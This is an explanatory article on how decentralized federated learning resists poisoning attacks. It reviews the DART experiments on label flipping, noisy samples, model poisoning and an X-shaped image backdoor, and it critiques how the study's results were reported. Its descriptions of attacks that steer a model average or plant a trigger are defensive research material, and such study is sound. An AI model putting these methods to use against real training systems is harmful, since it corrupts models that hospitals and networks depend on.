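# How robust decentralized federated learning models are to attack

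## What decentralized federated learning is and how it is attacked

Decentralized federated learning (DFL) lets many computers train a machine learning model together without sharing their data and without a server to coordinate them. A model here is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and training means adjusting them until the model makes few errors on example data. Each computer, or node, trains on its own data, sends the resulting parameters to the nodes it is connected to, and combines the parameters it receives with its own.

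Decentralized federated learning grew out of centralized federated learning (CFL), which Google developed in 2016 and first applied to its Gboard phone keyboard. In CFL, a server sends the current model to participants, called clients, which train it on their own data and send it back. The server then averages their models into the next version. *Centralized vs Decentralized Federated Learning* (Medjadji, Leduc and colleagues, 2026) dates the first serverless version to 2018 and notes that most applications still rely on a server.

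The main argument for dropping the server is that every client depends on it. *Connectivity-Aware Client Selection in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) lists hardware failures, network outages and attacks on the server, any of which can halt training or corrupt the model for everyone. The survey *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds that every client has to trust the server to average the models correctly. In DFL, each node has to trust its neighbours instead, because it blends in their models without being able to inspect their data or training.

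### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. In the synchronous version, the simplest to analyse, every node goes through the same three steps at the same time.

1. Local training. The node starts from the model it already holds and adjusts the parameters in small steps that lower the error on its own data.
2. Exchange. The node sends its adjusted parameters to each neighbour and receives theirs. The topology, a graph such as a ring, a star or a fully connected network, determines who counts as a neighbour.
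3. Aggregation. The node combines its own model with the received ones under some aggregation rule, and the result is its starting point for the next round.

Each node holds its own model, so a network of ten nodes always has ten models instead of one shared model. These models drift apart during local training and move closer together during aggregation.

The simplest aggregation rule is a weighted average. Li and colleagues give it in the same form as Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*:

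$$\theta_i^{\text{new}} = \sum_{j \in N(i) \cup \{i\}} w_{ij}\,\theta_j$$

Here $\theta_j$ is node $j$'s model after local training, $N(i)$ is the set of node $i$'s neighbours, and $w_{ij}$ is the mixing weight, the fraction that node $j$'s model contributes to node $i$'s new model. For each node $i$, the mixing weights add up to 1.

Something has to fix those weights. Gabrielli and Tolomei use a standard choice, the Metropolis weights. If $d_i$ is the degree of node $i$, meaning its number of neighbours, then the two ends of a link give each other the weight

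$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + \max(d_i, d_j)}$$

and each node keeps whatever remains for its own model. Take three nodes in a line, a–b–c. The end nodes have degree 1 and the middle node has degree 2, so each of the two links gets 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3. Node a has one link and keeps 2/3, node c likewise, and node b has two links and keeps 1/3.

| New model of | from a | from b | from c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
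| b | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| c | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

To see how a bad model spreads along this line, suppose an attacker controls node a and sends the value 100 for some parameter in every round, while b and c start at 0 and do no local training. After one round b is at 33.3 and c is still at 0. After two rounds they are at 44.4 and 11.1, and after three they are at 51.9 and 22.2. If the attacker persists, both approach 100. In a real run, honest training pushes the parameter back in every round, so the damage depends on whether the attack or the training is stronger.

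Each column of the table adds up to 1, as does each row. In a connected network of honest nodes, repeated averaging with such weights brings every node to the plain average of all the starting models, so every node has equal influence on the result. If the columns didn't all add up to 1, some nodes would have more influence than others. For example, if every node gave equal weight to itself and each neighbour, b's model would contribute 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/2 = 4/3 in total and a's only 5/6, so an attacker at b would gain influence. A description of an experiment is therefore incomplete if it says that the nodes average their models but doesn't give the weights.

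CFL fits the same formula. With equal amounts of data, each of $n$ clients contributes $1/n$ to everyone's next model, whatever its position. Li and colleagues describe CFL as a DFL network in the shape of a star. Gabrielli and Tolomei more carefully note that the wiring is a star, but each client receives the average that a fully connected network would compute. In a DFL star with ten nodes and Metropolis weights, by contrast, each outer node keeps 9/10 of its own model and takes 1/10 from the hub, so an update from one outer node needs two rounds to reach another and arrives heavily diluted.

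### Where it is in use or planned

Much of the work on DFL is still research and design. Medjadji and colleagues point to studies for connected vehicles, wireless networks and drones. Perin, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy, Explainable, and Sustainable Decentralized Intelligence for 6G Networks*, propose that nodes at the edge of next-generation mobile networks jointly train intrusion detectors and traffic classifiers. Decentralization suits these networks because a detector of radio jamming has to react close to the antenna, and because the operators, vendors and tenants who share a network will often not accept a single owner of all the data. To limit the effect of malicious models, each node would mix its own model with a robust combination of its neighbours' models.

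Hospitals have already used a variant called swarm learning. ODELIA, an EU-funded consortium, develops it for breast cancer screening by MRI (CORDIS, *Periodic Reporting for period 1*). According to TU Dresden's *A Groundbreaking Approach to Medical AI*, the consortium aims to build the first open-source pan-European network of this kind. As part of that effort, Saldanha, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained detectors across institutions on 1,372 exams from the United States, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and tested them on 649 exams from Germany and Greece (*Swarm learning with weak supervision enables automatic breast cancer detection*). A real-world run across three centres produced better models than local training did, according to EIBIR's *The project ODELIA publishes groundbreaking AI research for cancer screening*. *SwarmMAP* applies the same method to labelling cell types in genetic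 data, with three peers that average their models, weighted by dataset size.

Swarm learning has no permanent server. In each round, one randomly selected client does the averaging for all clients (*Decentralized Personalization for Federated Medical Image Segmentation via Gossip Contrastive Mutual Learning*, 2025), rather than each client averaging with its neighbours. If the selected client is malicious, it has a server's power until the next round. Measurements of how well ring and star networks withstand attack therefore cannot be assumed to apply to swarm learning.

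The data in these applications usually differ from node to node. *Exploring Federated Learning for Thermal Urban Feature Segmentation* (2025) compared centralized and decentralized training on thermal images that drones took over two cities, and the two sets of images differed considerably. Such data are called non-IID, where IID stands for "independent and identically distributed". An experimenter gets IID data by shuffling one dataset and dividing it evenly, so that every node holds a fair sample of the whole. With non-IID data, one node may hold mostly sevens and another mostly fours, or one hospital may see older patients than the next. Honest nodes with different data produce different models, so a malicious model stands out less, and a defence that discards unusual models may discard one from an honest hospital with unusual patients.

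### The kinds of attack

Li and colleagues distinguish passive adversaries, who follow the protocol but try to extract private information from what they receive, from active ones, who may deviate from the protocol in any way. A node controlled by an active adversary is usually called Byzantine or malicious. Robustness concerns active adversaries, whose attacks are called poisoning. *DART* (Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a framework for measuring the robustness of DFL models, classifies poisoning attacks both by what the attacker wants and by what the attacker alters.

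An untargeted attack aims to make the model worse at everything. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019), a study of CFL, likens the result to a denial of service and gives the example of a firm that sabotages a competitor's system. A targeted attack aims at one chosen error, such as reading handwritten sevens as fours, and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour intact. In a backdoor attack, the chosen error occurs only when the input carries a certain mark, which can be artificial, like a small symbol in the corner of an image, or natural, like a striped background of a certain colour. Feng and colleagues list backdoors separately, but a backdoor is best understood as a kind of targeted attack, since the attacker still aims at one chosen error. Users are much less likely to notice a backdoor than an untargeted attack, because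 the model still passes ordinary tests.

An attacker can alter the training data or the model itself. Data poisoning covers changing labels, adding noise to the examples and inserting fake ones. The malicious node then trains normally on the bad data, which limits how far its model can differ from those of honest nodes. Data poisoning can be untargeted, such as giving every example a random label, or targeted, such as labeling every seven as a "4".

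In model poisoning, the attacker changes the parameters directly before sending them, and plain averaging does not limit the change. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work on CFL showing that a single compromised client can set the average to any value. For example, suppose node b on the line above averages three models with weight 1/3 each. If the attacker at a wants b to end up at the value $T$, the attacker sends $3T - \theta_b - \theta_c$. An attacker who cannot learn $\theta_b$ and $\theta_c in time cannot set the average precisely, but can still ruin b's model by sending extremely large values.

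Enormous values are easy to filter out, so subtler attacks stay within the normal range. A Little Is Enough, an attack described by Li and colleagues, takes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the honest updates and sends $\mu - \epsilon\sigma$, with $\epsilon$ small enough that the update looks ordinary. Fang and colleagues used optimization to choose a malicious model that pushes the average as far as possible against the direction it would otherwise have taken. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, this raised a neural network's error rate from 0.11 to 0.75, even though the server used Krum, a rule meant to withstand malicious clients. In the same study, flipping labels had little effect against the robust rules.

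### What changes for the attacker without a server

A malicious client in CFL sees its own data, its own model and the averaged model that the server returns. In DFL, as Feng and colleagues point out, the attacker also receives each neighbour's model separately and can tune an attack to those models. For CFL, Fang and colleagues considered an attacker who knows only the compromised devices and one who knows every client's data and model. They thought the second case hardly realistic and used it as an upper bound. A DFL attacker knows more than the first and less than the second. It receives its neighbours' models through the protocol, which is enough to estimate the neighbourhood's $\mu$ and $\sigma$, but it does not see their data or the models of distant nodes.

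An attacker can also do more in DFL than in CFL. A CFL client sends its model only to the server, which returns the same result to every client. A DFL attacker can send different models to different neighbours, and the neighbours can't compare what they received unless the protocol adds a check. The attacker can also withhold information. If three clients are connected in a line a–b–c, everything c could learn from a's data passes through b, so an attacker at b can block all of it.

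Attackers who are a minority in the whole network can still be a majority among one node's neighbours. Suppose two nodes in a ring of ten are malicious and have one honest node between them. If a server averaged all ten models equally, the attackers would contribute 20% of the result. In the ring, every node has two neighbours and all the Metropolis weights are 1/3, so the honest node between the attackers takes two thirds of its new model from them.

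Decentralization also makes some attacks harder, however. Gabrielli and Tolomei observe that in CFL a poisoned update that gets past the server reaches every client in a single round, whereas in a sparse DFL network it travels one link per round and weakens along the way. DFL also has no server to capture. Feng and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that DFL is no more robust than CFL, because it removes the single point of failure but exposes more places to attack. This argument does not quantify either effect. According to Li and colleagues, most of the attack literature assumes an honest server, so it does not cover attacks that capture the server.

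### What a robustness measurement has to fix

Most studies report accuracy and the F1-score. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly. The F1-score is the harmonic mean of precision (of the images the model labels as sevens, how many are sevens) and recall (of the real sevens, how many the model finds), so it is low whenever either of them is low. Researchers calculate it for each class and commonly average it over the classes. The two measures can differ sharply for a ruined model. A model that gives every image the same label in a balanced ten-class test has an accuracy of 10% but an average F1-score of only 1.8%. Many values in the tables of Feng and colleagues are close to 1.8%, most likely because the models collapsed in this way.

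Both measures are nearly useless for targeted attacks, because the model still classifies almost all inputs correctly. Researchers instead use the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of relevant test inputs on which the attacker's chosen error occurs, averaged over the honest nodes. The relevant inputs are the real sevens if the attacker wants sevens read as fours, and inputs that carry the mark if the attack is a backdoor. An ASR above zero does not prove that an attack worked, because a model trained without an attack also mistakes a few sevens for fours.

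A finding such as "with 30% malicious nodes, accuracy falls to 60%" means little until the experimenter has fixed, and reported, a number of choices:

- The attack, with its strength and with what the attacker knows.
- The attacker share. This is a percentage of the whole network, and the ring of ten shows how far it can differ from the share in one node's neighbourhood.
- The attackers' positions. Gabrielli and Tolomei found no common practice in earlier studies, which variously drew the malicious nodes at random, fixed them beforehand or placed them ad hoc. A defence can then look effective merely because the attackers sit where they reach few honest nodes.
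- The topology, including the number of nodes, and the number of rounds, since bad models need time to travel.
- The data split: how much data each node holds, and whether the split is IID.
- The aggregation rule, with its mixing weights or thresholds.
- The metric, and the nodes over which the average runs. An average of 50% can describe a network where every node is half broken or one where half the nodes are fine.

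Measuring the effect of an attack also requires a baseline, and the obvious one is a clean run, the same experiment without attackers. Gabrielli and Tolomei define the damage as the distance from a clean run with the same starting parameters, data split and random numbers, so that any difference comes from the attack. Medjadji and colleagues trained on MNIST without attackers, and with eight participants DFL on a fully connected network reached 97.16% accuracy while CFL reached 89.83%. If both used plain averaging over equal shares of data, they should have computed nearly the same models, so the seven-point gap probably comes from details of the implementation. Anyone who compared the two systems only under attack could mistake that gap for a difference in robustness.

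The second comparison is the local-only baseline, which is the accuracy a node reaches by training alone. No attacker on the network can lower it, and any node can fall back on it. *Simplified Swarm Learning Framework for Robust and Scalable Diagnostic Services* (2025) gives an example from cancer pathology, without attackers, in which one of four nodes held only 10% of the data. It measured AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. The node reached 0.619 alone and 0.640 with its peers, while a model trained on everyone's data in one place reached 0.716. Joint training thus raised the node's AUC by about 0.02. An attack that lowered the joint result by 0.03 would look mild compared with the clean run, but it would leave the node worse off than if it had trained alone.

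With non-IID data, the baseline also depends on the test set. A node trained alone on only sevens and fours will score badly on a test of all ten digits, but perhaps very well on the sevens and fours it encounters in use. Under the same attack, joint training can therefore beat training alone on the first test but not on the second.

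## DART: five attacks on networks without a defence

In a network that uses plain averaging, one malicious node among ten can ruin every model or leave them all almost untouched, depending on the attack. This result comes from experiments with DART, a software module for staging attacks on DFL, which Feng and colleagues published in the journal *Array* in September 2024. The experiments cover five attacks and seven aggregation rules, including plain averaging. Because plain averaging offers no protection, its results show how much damage each attack does without a defence.

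### Attacks inside a training platform

*Fedstellar* (Martínez Beltrán, Perales Gómez and colleagues, 2024) introduced a platform for DFL experiments, and DART adds an attack component and a defence component to it. The platform has three layers. The experimenter uses the frontend, a web interface, to choose the dataset, the topology, the number of rounds, the attack, the share of malicious nodes and the aggregation rule. The controller turns these choices into a configuration file for each node, which also sets whether the node is honest or malicious. The core then starts each node in its own Docker container, an isolated environment that behaves much like a separate computer, and runs the training.

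Every node goes through rounds of training, exchange and aggregation. In a data attack, a malicious node alters its dataset once, before the first round. In a model attack, it alters its newly trained parameters before sending them.

The published pseudocode for the attack on the model contains an error. It poisons the list of received models, M, which is empty at that point. Feng and colleagues describe the attacker as altering its own trained model, so M is probably a typo for m.

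A malicious node in DART still averages its neighbours' models, as honest nodes do. If it poisons only its data, it starts each round from much the same model as the honest nodes and can move away from it only as far as one round of training on bad data takes it. A DFL attacker can see its neighbours' models, but none of the five attacks adapts to them, so the results describe fairly unsophisticated attackers.

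Fedstellar's owner archived the code on 12 July 2024, two months before DART appeared in print, and moved to a redesigned successor called NEBULA, which is open source and keeps the division into frontend, controller and core. Its developers work with the University of Murcia, the University of Zurich and armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement office. The paper *NEBULA* (Martínez Beltrán, Bovet and colleagues, September 2025) describes a live demonstration on ten containers and on ten Raspberry Pi 4 computers, in which some nodes begin label flipping or model poisoning while the audience watches the models degrade and recover. It gives no accuracy figures. NEBULA is also designed for asynchronous training, where nodes don't wait for one another, whereas all of DART's experiments were synchronous, so results from repeating them on the new platform may differ unless training is synchronous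 there too.

### Ten nodes, three datasets

All the experiments use ten nodes, which train for ten rounds. Each round has three epochs, or passes over the node's data, so every node goes through its data 30 times.

Feng and colleagues used three standard collections of small images, each with ten classes. MNIST contains handwritten digits and FashionMNIST contains clothing. Both are in greyscale at 28 × 28 pixels, and each has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of animals and vehicles at 32 × 32 pixels, with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. For the two greyscale sets, they used a small network with layers of 256, 128 and 10 units. For CIFAR-10, which is harder, they used a convolutional network designed for mobile phones.

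Each node received an equal IID share of the training images, either 6,000 or 5,000. *Leveraging MTD to Mitigate Poisoning Attacks in Decentralized FL with Non-IID Data* (2024) used Fedstellar for the harder non-IID case, which DART leaves out.

The attacker share is 0, 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90%. Feng and colleagues point out that a single attacker can control more than half the nodes by running many of them under false identities, which is called a Sybil attack. With ten nodes, a 90% share leaves only one honest node, so the "average over honest nodes" is that node's score.

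The fixed topologies are the fully connected network, the ring and the star. Feng and colleagues also generated random small-world networks with the Watts–Strogatz method, which starts from a ring in which each node is linked to its few nearest neighbours and then redirects some links at random. Nodes in these networks had an average of 2, 4, 6 or 8 neighbours.

Feng and colleagues don't report all the choices that a robustness measurement requires. They don't explain how they picked the malicious nodes, which matters greatly in a star network, and they report neither the number of repetitions nor any margin of error. They name the averaging rule, FedAvg, but not the mixing weights. With equal datasets, FedAvg normally weights every model equally, so the calculations below assume equal weights.

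### The five attacks

Three of the attacks are untargeted:

- Untargeted label flipping. The malicious node replaces all the labels in its training set at random.
- Sample poisoning. The malicious node adds "30%" Gaussian noise, meaning random values from a bell curve, to all its training images and leaves the labels alone.
- Random model poisoning. The malicious node trains normally, then adds "30%" Gaussian noise to its parameters before sending them. It repeats this in every round.

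The other two are targeted:

- Targeted label flipping. The malicious node relabels every 7 in its training set as a 4. In FashionMNIST, where the classes also have numbers, this teaches the model that sneakers are coats, and in CIFAR-10 that horses are deer.
- Backdoor. The malicious node draws an X, 10 × 10 pixels in size, in the top right corner of its training images of class 4. The labels stay correct, and the model learns to associate the X with class 4.

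The X is not a subtle mark. Its square takes up 100 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, or 13%.

For the untargeted attacks, Feng and colleagues report the average F1-score over the honest nodes. For the targeted ones they use two versions of the attack success rate (ASR). Let $c_{ij}$ be the number of test images whose true class is $i$ and which the model assigns to class $j$. For targeted label flipping with source class $src$ (the sevens) and target class $t$ (the fours),

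$$\text{ASR}_{\text{targeted}} = \frac{c_{src,t}}{\sum_j c_{src,j}}$$

The denominator is the number of all real sevens. If a test set has 1,000 of them and the model classifies 700 as sevens, 250 as fours and 50 as something else, the ASR is 250/1,000 = 25%.

For the backdoor, any class can be the source, so the count runs over all of them:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{backdoor}} = \frac{\sum_j c_{j,t} - c_{t,t}}{|D| - c_{t,t}}$$

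Here $|D|$ is the number of test images, all of which carry the X. The numerator is the number of images that the model classifies as fours, minus those that are fours. Suppose there are 10,000 images, 1,000 of each class, and the model assigns 5,475 to class 4, of which 950 are fours. The ASR is (5,475 − 950)/(10,000 − 950) = 4,525/9,050 = 50%. The denominator excludes only the correctly classified fours, so it still includes the 50 misclassified ones. Dividing by the 9,000 images of other classes would be cleaner, but would change the result here by only 0.3 points.

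### How much damage the untargeted attacks do

The table gives the average F1-score of the honest nodes in a fully connected network with plain averaging.

| Attack | Dataset | 10% attackers | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random model poisoning | MNIST | 19.5 | 15.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| | FashionMNIST | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
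| Untargeted label flipping | MNIST | 94.1 | 95.9 | 82.7 | 35.2 | 0.9 |
| | FashionMNIST | 84.5 | 79.4 | 47.9 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 72.9 | 70.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Sample poisoning | MNIST | 97.3 | 96.3 | 93.9 | 91.3 | 75.8 |
| | FashionMNIST | 83.8 | 71.2 | 69.2 | 64.1 | 57.0 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 69.9 | 58.9 | 21.9 | 8.0 | 3.2 |

Random model poisoning is by far the most destructive of the five attacks. Feng and colleagues describe a significant reduction at 10% attackers and near-total destruction above 30%, but in their own results on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, a single attacker already lowers the F1-score to 1.8%, the score of a model that gives every image the same label.

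The strength of this attack is unclear because Feng and colleagues don't define what the "30%" of noise refers to. The noise was probably large compared with the parameters. In a fully connected network of ten, one attacker contributes a tenth of the average, so noise worth 30% of each parameter's size would typically change each parameter of the average by about 3%, which seems far too little to destroy a model. If the noise was large, the result mainly confirms that plain averaging has no protection against extreme values, and even a simple check on the size of incoming parameters might stop the attack.

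Label flipping needs many more attackers. With 30% attackers, it lowers scores by a few points at most. Models collapse at 50% on CIFAR-10, at 70% on FashionMNIST and between 70% and 90% on MNIST. "About 50%" is a fair summary only with the caveat that MNIST models still reach 83% at that share.

DART's label flipping probably replaces each label with a random *different* one, though the description mentions only random replacement. The last MNIST value for this attack is 0.9%. In a ten-class test, a model that guesses at random scores about 10%, and even a collapsed one scores around 1.8%, so a model that scores 0.9% has to avoid the right answer systematically. It would learn to do so if, for example, no seven in the attackers' data was labelled a seven.

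If so, the share of wrong labels can't by itself explain the collapse. If all ten datasets were pooled, seven of them with flipped labels, an image of a 7 would have the correct label in 30% of cases and each of the nine wrong labels in about 8%. The correct label would still be the most common, so a model trained on the pooled data could in principle learn it. Yet the honest nodes on MNIST fell to 35%, so much of the damage seems to come from averaging the parameters of models that have learned incompatible things.

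Sample poisoning does the least damage at high attacker shares. Feng and colleagues suggest that the noise doesn't always cover every feature of an image, so the model can still learn some patterns. They also write that the attack shows its effect only above 50% attackers, but this is true of MNIST at best. On CIFAR-10 the F1-score falls from 70% with one attacker to 59% with three and 22% with five. At a 30% share, noisy images do more harm than flipped labels on both FashionMNIST (71% against 79%) and CIFAR-10 (59% against 70%). The ranking of the two attacks therefore depends on the share of attackers, and smaller shares are more realistic.

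### Targeted attacks and the F1-score

Feng and colleagues found that targeted attacks did not significantly lower the F1-score on any dataset, even when 90% of the nodes were malicious. This is unsurprising for the backdoor attack, since the test images used to compute the F1-score don't contain the X that triggers it.

Targeted label flipping can lower the average F1-score only by a limited amount. If a model reads every seven as a four and makes no other mistake, its F1-score for sevens is 0. Its recall for fours is 1, but its precision is 1/2 because half the images it labels as fours are sevens, so the F1-score for fours is 2/3. The other eight classes score 1, which makes the average 86.7%. A completely successful attack therefore lowers the average by about 13 points. That drop is noticeable, but an observer who didn't know the clean score could easily attribute it to poor training.

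The success rates tell the attacks apart much better. These are again for the fully connected network with plain averaging:

| Attack | Dataset | 10% attackers | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted label flipping | MNIST | 0.4 | 25.5 | 74.9 | 76.5 | 78.8 |
| | FashionMNIST | 0.4 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 49.8 | 65.9 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 4.9 | 18.7 | 41.0 | 47.5 |
| Backdoor | MNIST | 22.7 | 77.2 | 87.8 | 93.1 | 83.1 |
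| | FashionMNIST | 12.3 | 65.2 | 62.7 | 70.8 | 72.1 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 2.6 | 38.3 | 46.7 | 60.2 | 71.6 |

Feng and colleagues report that backdoors succeed more than half the time on MNIST and FashionMNIST when 30% of the nodes are malicious. On CIFAR-10, the success rate is only 46.7% when half the nodes are malicious, and 46.5% with a central server. At that share, it exceeds 50% only in the ring (51.1%) and the star (52.6%). The paper nevertheless states that backdoors succeed more than half the time on all three datasets once more than 30% of the nodes are malicious.

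Feng and colleagues' statement that targeted label flipping takes at least 50% attackers to achieve similar results holds only for MNIST. With 50% attackers, the attack's success rate is 19% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on FashionMNIST. On CIFAR-10, the rate stays below 50% even when 90% of nodes are malicious.

Backdoors probably spread more easily because the honest nodes' data does not counteract them. Honest nodes hold thousands of correctly labelled images of the source class, and each round of training on these pulls the model back towards the correct answer. They hold no images with an X, so their training does not directly undo the association between the X and class 4. This also makes the backdoor the more worrying of the two attacks at realistic attacker shares. On MNIST, when three in ten nodes are attackers, models misread 77% of marked digits.

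### The comparison with a central server

Feng and colleagues also ran every attack on CFL and concluded that CFL and fully connected DFL are about equally robust. With plain averaging, the results for the two differ by at most 5.5 percentage points across all 75 combinations of five attacks, three datasets and five attacker shares.

The DFL and CFL results could hardly have differed much, since a fully connected network with equal weights computes the same average as a server. The attackers in DART neither exploit the models they receive nor send different models to different neighbours, which are the main things an attacker can do in DFL but not in CFL. The comparison is a good check that the software works, but it is not evidence on whether DFL is less robust than CFL against an attacker who takes advantage of there being no server.

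The gaps within the 75 pairs also show roughly how much a DART result can vary from run to run, because the two systems should give the same result apart from chance and small details of implementation. A difference of four or five points between two topologies or two defences is therefore weak evidence on its own.

Some results suggest larger irregularities. In the FashionMNIST star, the F1-score under sample poisoning is 22.8% with seven attackers but 45.3% with nine. More attackers should not raise the score, so the attackers' positions or chance must account for some 20 points. The backdoor results for the ring and the star on FashionMNIST are also identical to one decimal place at 30, 50 and 70% attackers (73.1, 70.1 and 83.6%). Separate experiments seldom agree so exactly, so this may be a copying error.

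### Are denser networks more robust?

The main finding about topology is that denser networks withstand attack better. In the random small-world networks, models with an average of 8 neighbours did best against all three untargeted attacks, those with 6 came second, and those with 2 did worst. Feng and colleagues also report that targeted attacks had higher success rates in sparse networks, although for backdoors the difference becomes small when attackers make up more than 50% of the network.

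DART's wording on the ring and the star is contradictory. It first states that both are less robust than the fully connected network, then in the next paragraph that the sparser ring and star show "a lower decrease in F1-Score". The results support the first claim, at least for untargeted attacks, where the ring scores below the fully connected network in every case.

Lower scores under attack are not quite the same as lower robustness, though. The tables of results start at 10% attackers and contain no clean run for each topology, so one can't subtract the score that a ring would reach without attackers. On MNIST it looks as if this matters a good deal:

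| F1-score on MNIST | 10% attackers | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample poisoning, fully connected | 97.3 | 96.3 | 93.9 | 91.3 | 75.8 |
| Sample poisoning, ring | 88.0 | 85.9 | 84.0 | 81.3 | 64.6 |
| Label flipping, fully connected | 94.1 | 95.9 | 82.7 | 35.2 | 0.9 |
| Label flipping, ring | 88.0 | 87.5 | 42.3 | 15.5 | 0.4 |

Under sample poisoning, the ring is 9 points behind with one attacker and 11 points behind with nine. The gap hardly widens as attackers are added, so sparseness probably doesn't make this attack more effective. More likely, the ring is behind even without an attack, because its nodes learn less from one another in ten rounds. Under label flipping, the gap grows from 6 points with one attacker to 40 with five. Sparse networks do seem more vulnerable to this attack, because that growth is too large to be explained by a gap that exists without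 an attack.

Targeted label flipping doesn't follow the density rule in the ring. Its success rate is lower there than in the fully connected network in 8 of the 15 combinations of dataset and attacker share, and higher mainly at the largest attacker shares. Backdoors follow the rule, with a higher success rate in the ring in all 15 combinations.

Feng and colleagues attribute the advantage of dense networks to dilution. A node with few neighbours averages few models, so one malicious model has a large effect. A node with many neighbours is more likely to receive a malicious model, but that model makes up a smaller part of the average. They build on an observation from earlier work on Voyager, a defence that rewires the network: the number of malicious neighbours of an honest node follows a hypergeometric distribution. This distribution describes draws without replacement, such as the number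 of aces in a hand of cards.

One can test the explanation on a small case. Let 3 of 10 nodes be malicious, and consider an honest node with $d$ neighbours chosen at random from the other 9. The probability that exactly $k$ of them are malicious is

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{3}{k}\binom{6}{d-k}}{\binom{9}{d}}$$

If the node has two neighbours, there are 36 possible pairs. Of these, 15 contain no attacker, 18 contain one and 3 contain two. The node therefore has a 58% chance of having at least one attacker as a neighbour and an 8% chance of having two.

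On average, a third of the neighbours are malicious, whatever their number, since 3 of the 9 other nodes are. The node also includes its own honest model in the average, so with equal weights the expected malicious weight is

$$\frac{d/3}{d+1}$$

| Neighbours | Chance of at least one attacker | Expected malicious weight | Largest possible malicious weight | Chance that attackers hold a majority of the weight |
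|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 22% | 67% | 8% |
| 4 | 88% | 27% | 60% | 5% |
| 6 | 99% | 29% | 43% | 0% |
| 8 | 100% | 30% | 33% | 0% |
| 9 (fully connected) | 100% | 30% | 30% | 0% |

The expected malicious weight rises with density, from 22% to 30%. Each malicious model is more diluted in a dense network, but the node receives more of them, and its own honest model is diluted too. Dilution therefore can't be the whole explanation, because if the average malicious weight decided the outcome, sparse networks would be more robust than dense ones.

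Density does reduce the variation between nodes. When each node has two neighbours, 42% of honest nodes have no malicious neighbour, half take a third of their new model from an attacker, and 8% take two thirds from attackers. In a fully connected network, every honest node takes exactly 30%. Whether the variation does harm depends on how the damage grows with the malicious weight. Under label flipping on MNIST, 30% malicious weight does almost no damage, while 70% ruins the model. Nodes with no malicious neighbour therefore do barely better than they would in a fully connected network, and nodes with two do much worse.

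The fully connected results allow a rough estimate of this effect. They suggest an F1-score of about 96% for a malicious weight of a third or less and about 43% for a weight of two thirds. The average over honest nodes with two neighbours would then be 0.92 × 96 + 0.08 × 43, or about 92%, compared with 96% in the fully connected network. The measured value for the ring is 87.5%. The estimate leaves out the spread of bad models beyond direct neighbours and any gap that exists without an attack, so it shows only that inequality between nodes can make the ring score lower than the fully connected network, even though the average node in the ring is less exposed.

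The ring does not protect nodes from random model poisoning, although the same logic suggests that a sparse network should do better against an attack that is ruinous even at a low weight, since some of its nodes have no malicious neighbour. With one attacker, the nine honest nodes in the MNIST ring average 8.2%. Their scores add up to 74%, so none of them can have kept a normal score of around 88%, not even the node five links away from the attacker. With weights of 1/3, a parameter value takes five rounds to reach that node and arrives at less than 1% of its original size. Ten rounds were enough for the noise to reach every node, and the failure of a model that far away is further evidence that the noise was enormous.

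DART has no experiments with more than ten nodes, which limits how far its results generalize. With ten nodes and eight neighbours each, every node is linked to all the others but one, so three attackers can't form a majority anywhere. In a network of 100 nodes, 30 of them malicious, again with eight neighbours each, an honest node has about a 5% chance that at least five of its neighbours are malicious, which would give attackers the majority of its average. This would happen to three or four of the 70 honest nodes. With two neighbours, the chance that both are malicious is 9%, about the same as in the ten-node network. Going from two to eight neighbours therefore removes the danger of a local majority in a network of ten, but only roughly halves it in a network of a hundred. DART's evidence for the benefit of density comes only from networks that are nearly fully connected.

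## DART: seven aggregation rules compared under attack

Under plain averaging, every received model affects the result, even an extreme one. In the second half of the DART experiments, Feng and colleagues repeated their five attacks with six other aggregation rules, which exclude suspicious models or limit their influence. Krum, Median, TrimmedMean and FLTrust come from centralized learning. Sentinel and Voyager come from the Zurich group that also built DART, so the group was comparing its own defences with older ones.

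Feng and colleagues rank Sentinel first and Voyager second against untargeted attacks. Their figures support that ranking when at least half the nodes are malicious. With fewer attackers, simpler rules usually score higher. Sentinel's scores are steady, but they may be little better than a node would get by training alone.

### Rules that compare the models with one another

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) lists the median, Krum and the trimmed mean as replacements for the server's averaging step. In DFL, each node applies such a rule to its own model and the models it receives.

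- Median. For each parameter separately, the node takes the middle value, or the average of the two middle values.
- TrimmedMean. For each parameter, the node discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.
- Krum. The node keeps the one model that lies closest to the others and discards the rest.

Krum measures closeness with a score for each model $i$, and the lowest score wins. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences, gives a score of this kind as

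$$s(i) = \sum_{j \neq i} \lVert \theta_i - \theta_j \rVert^2$$

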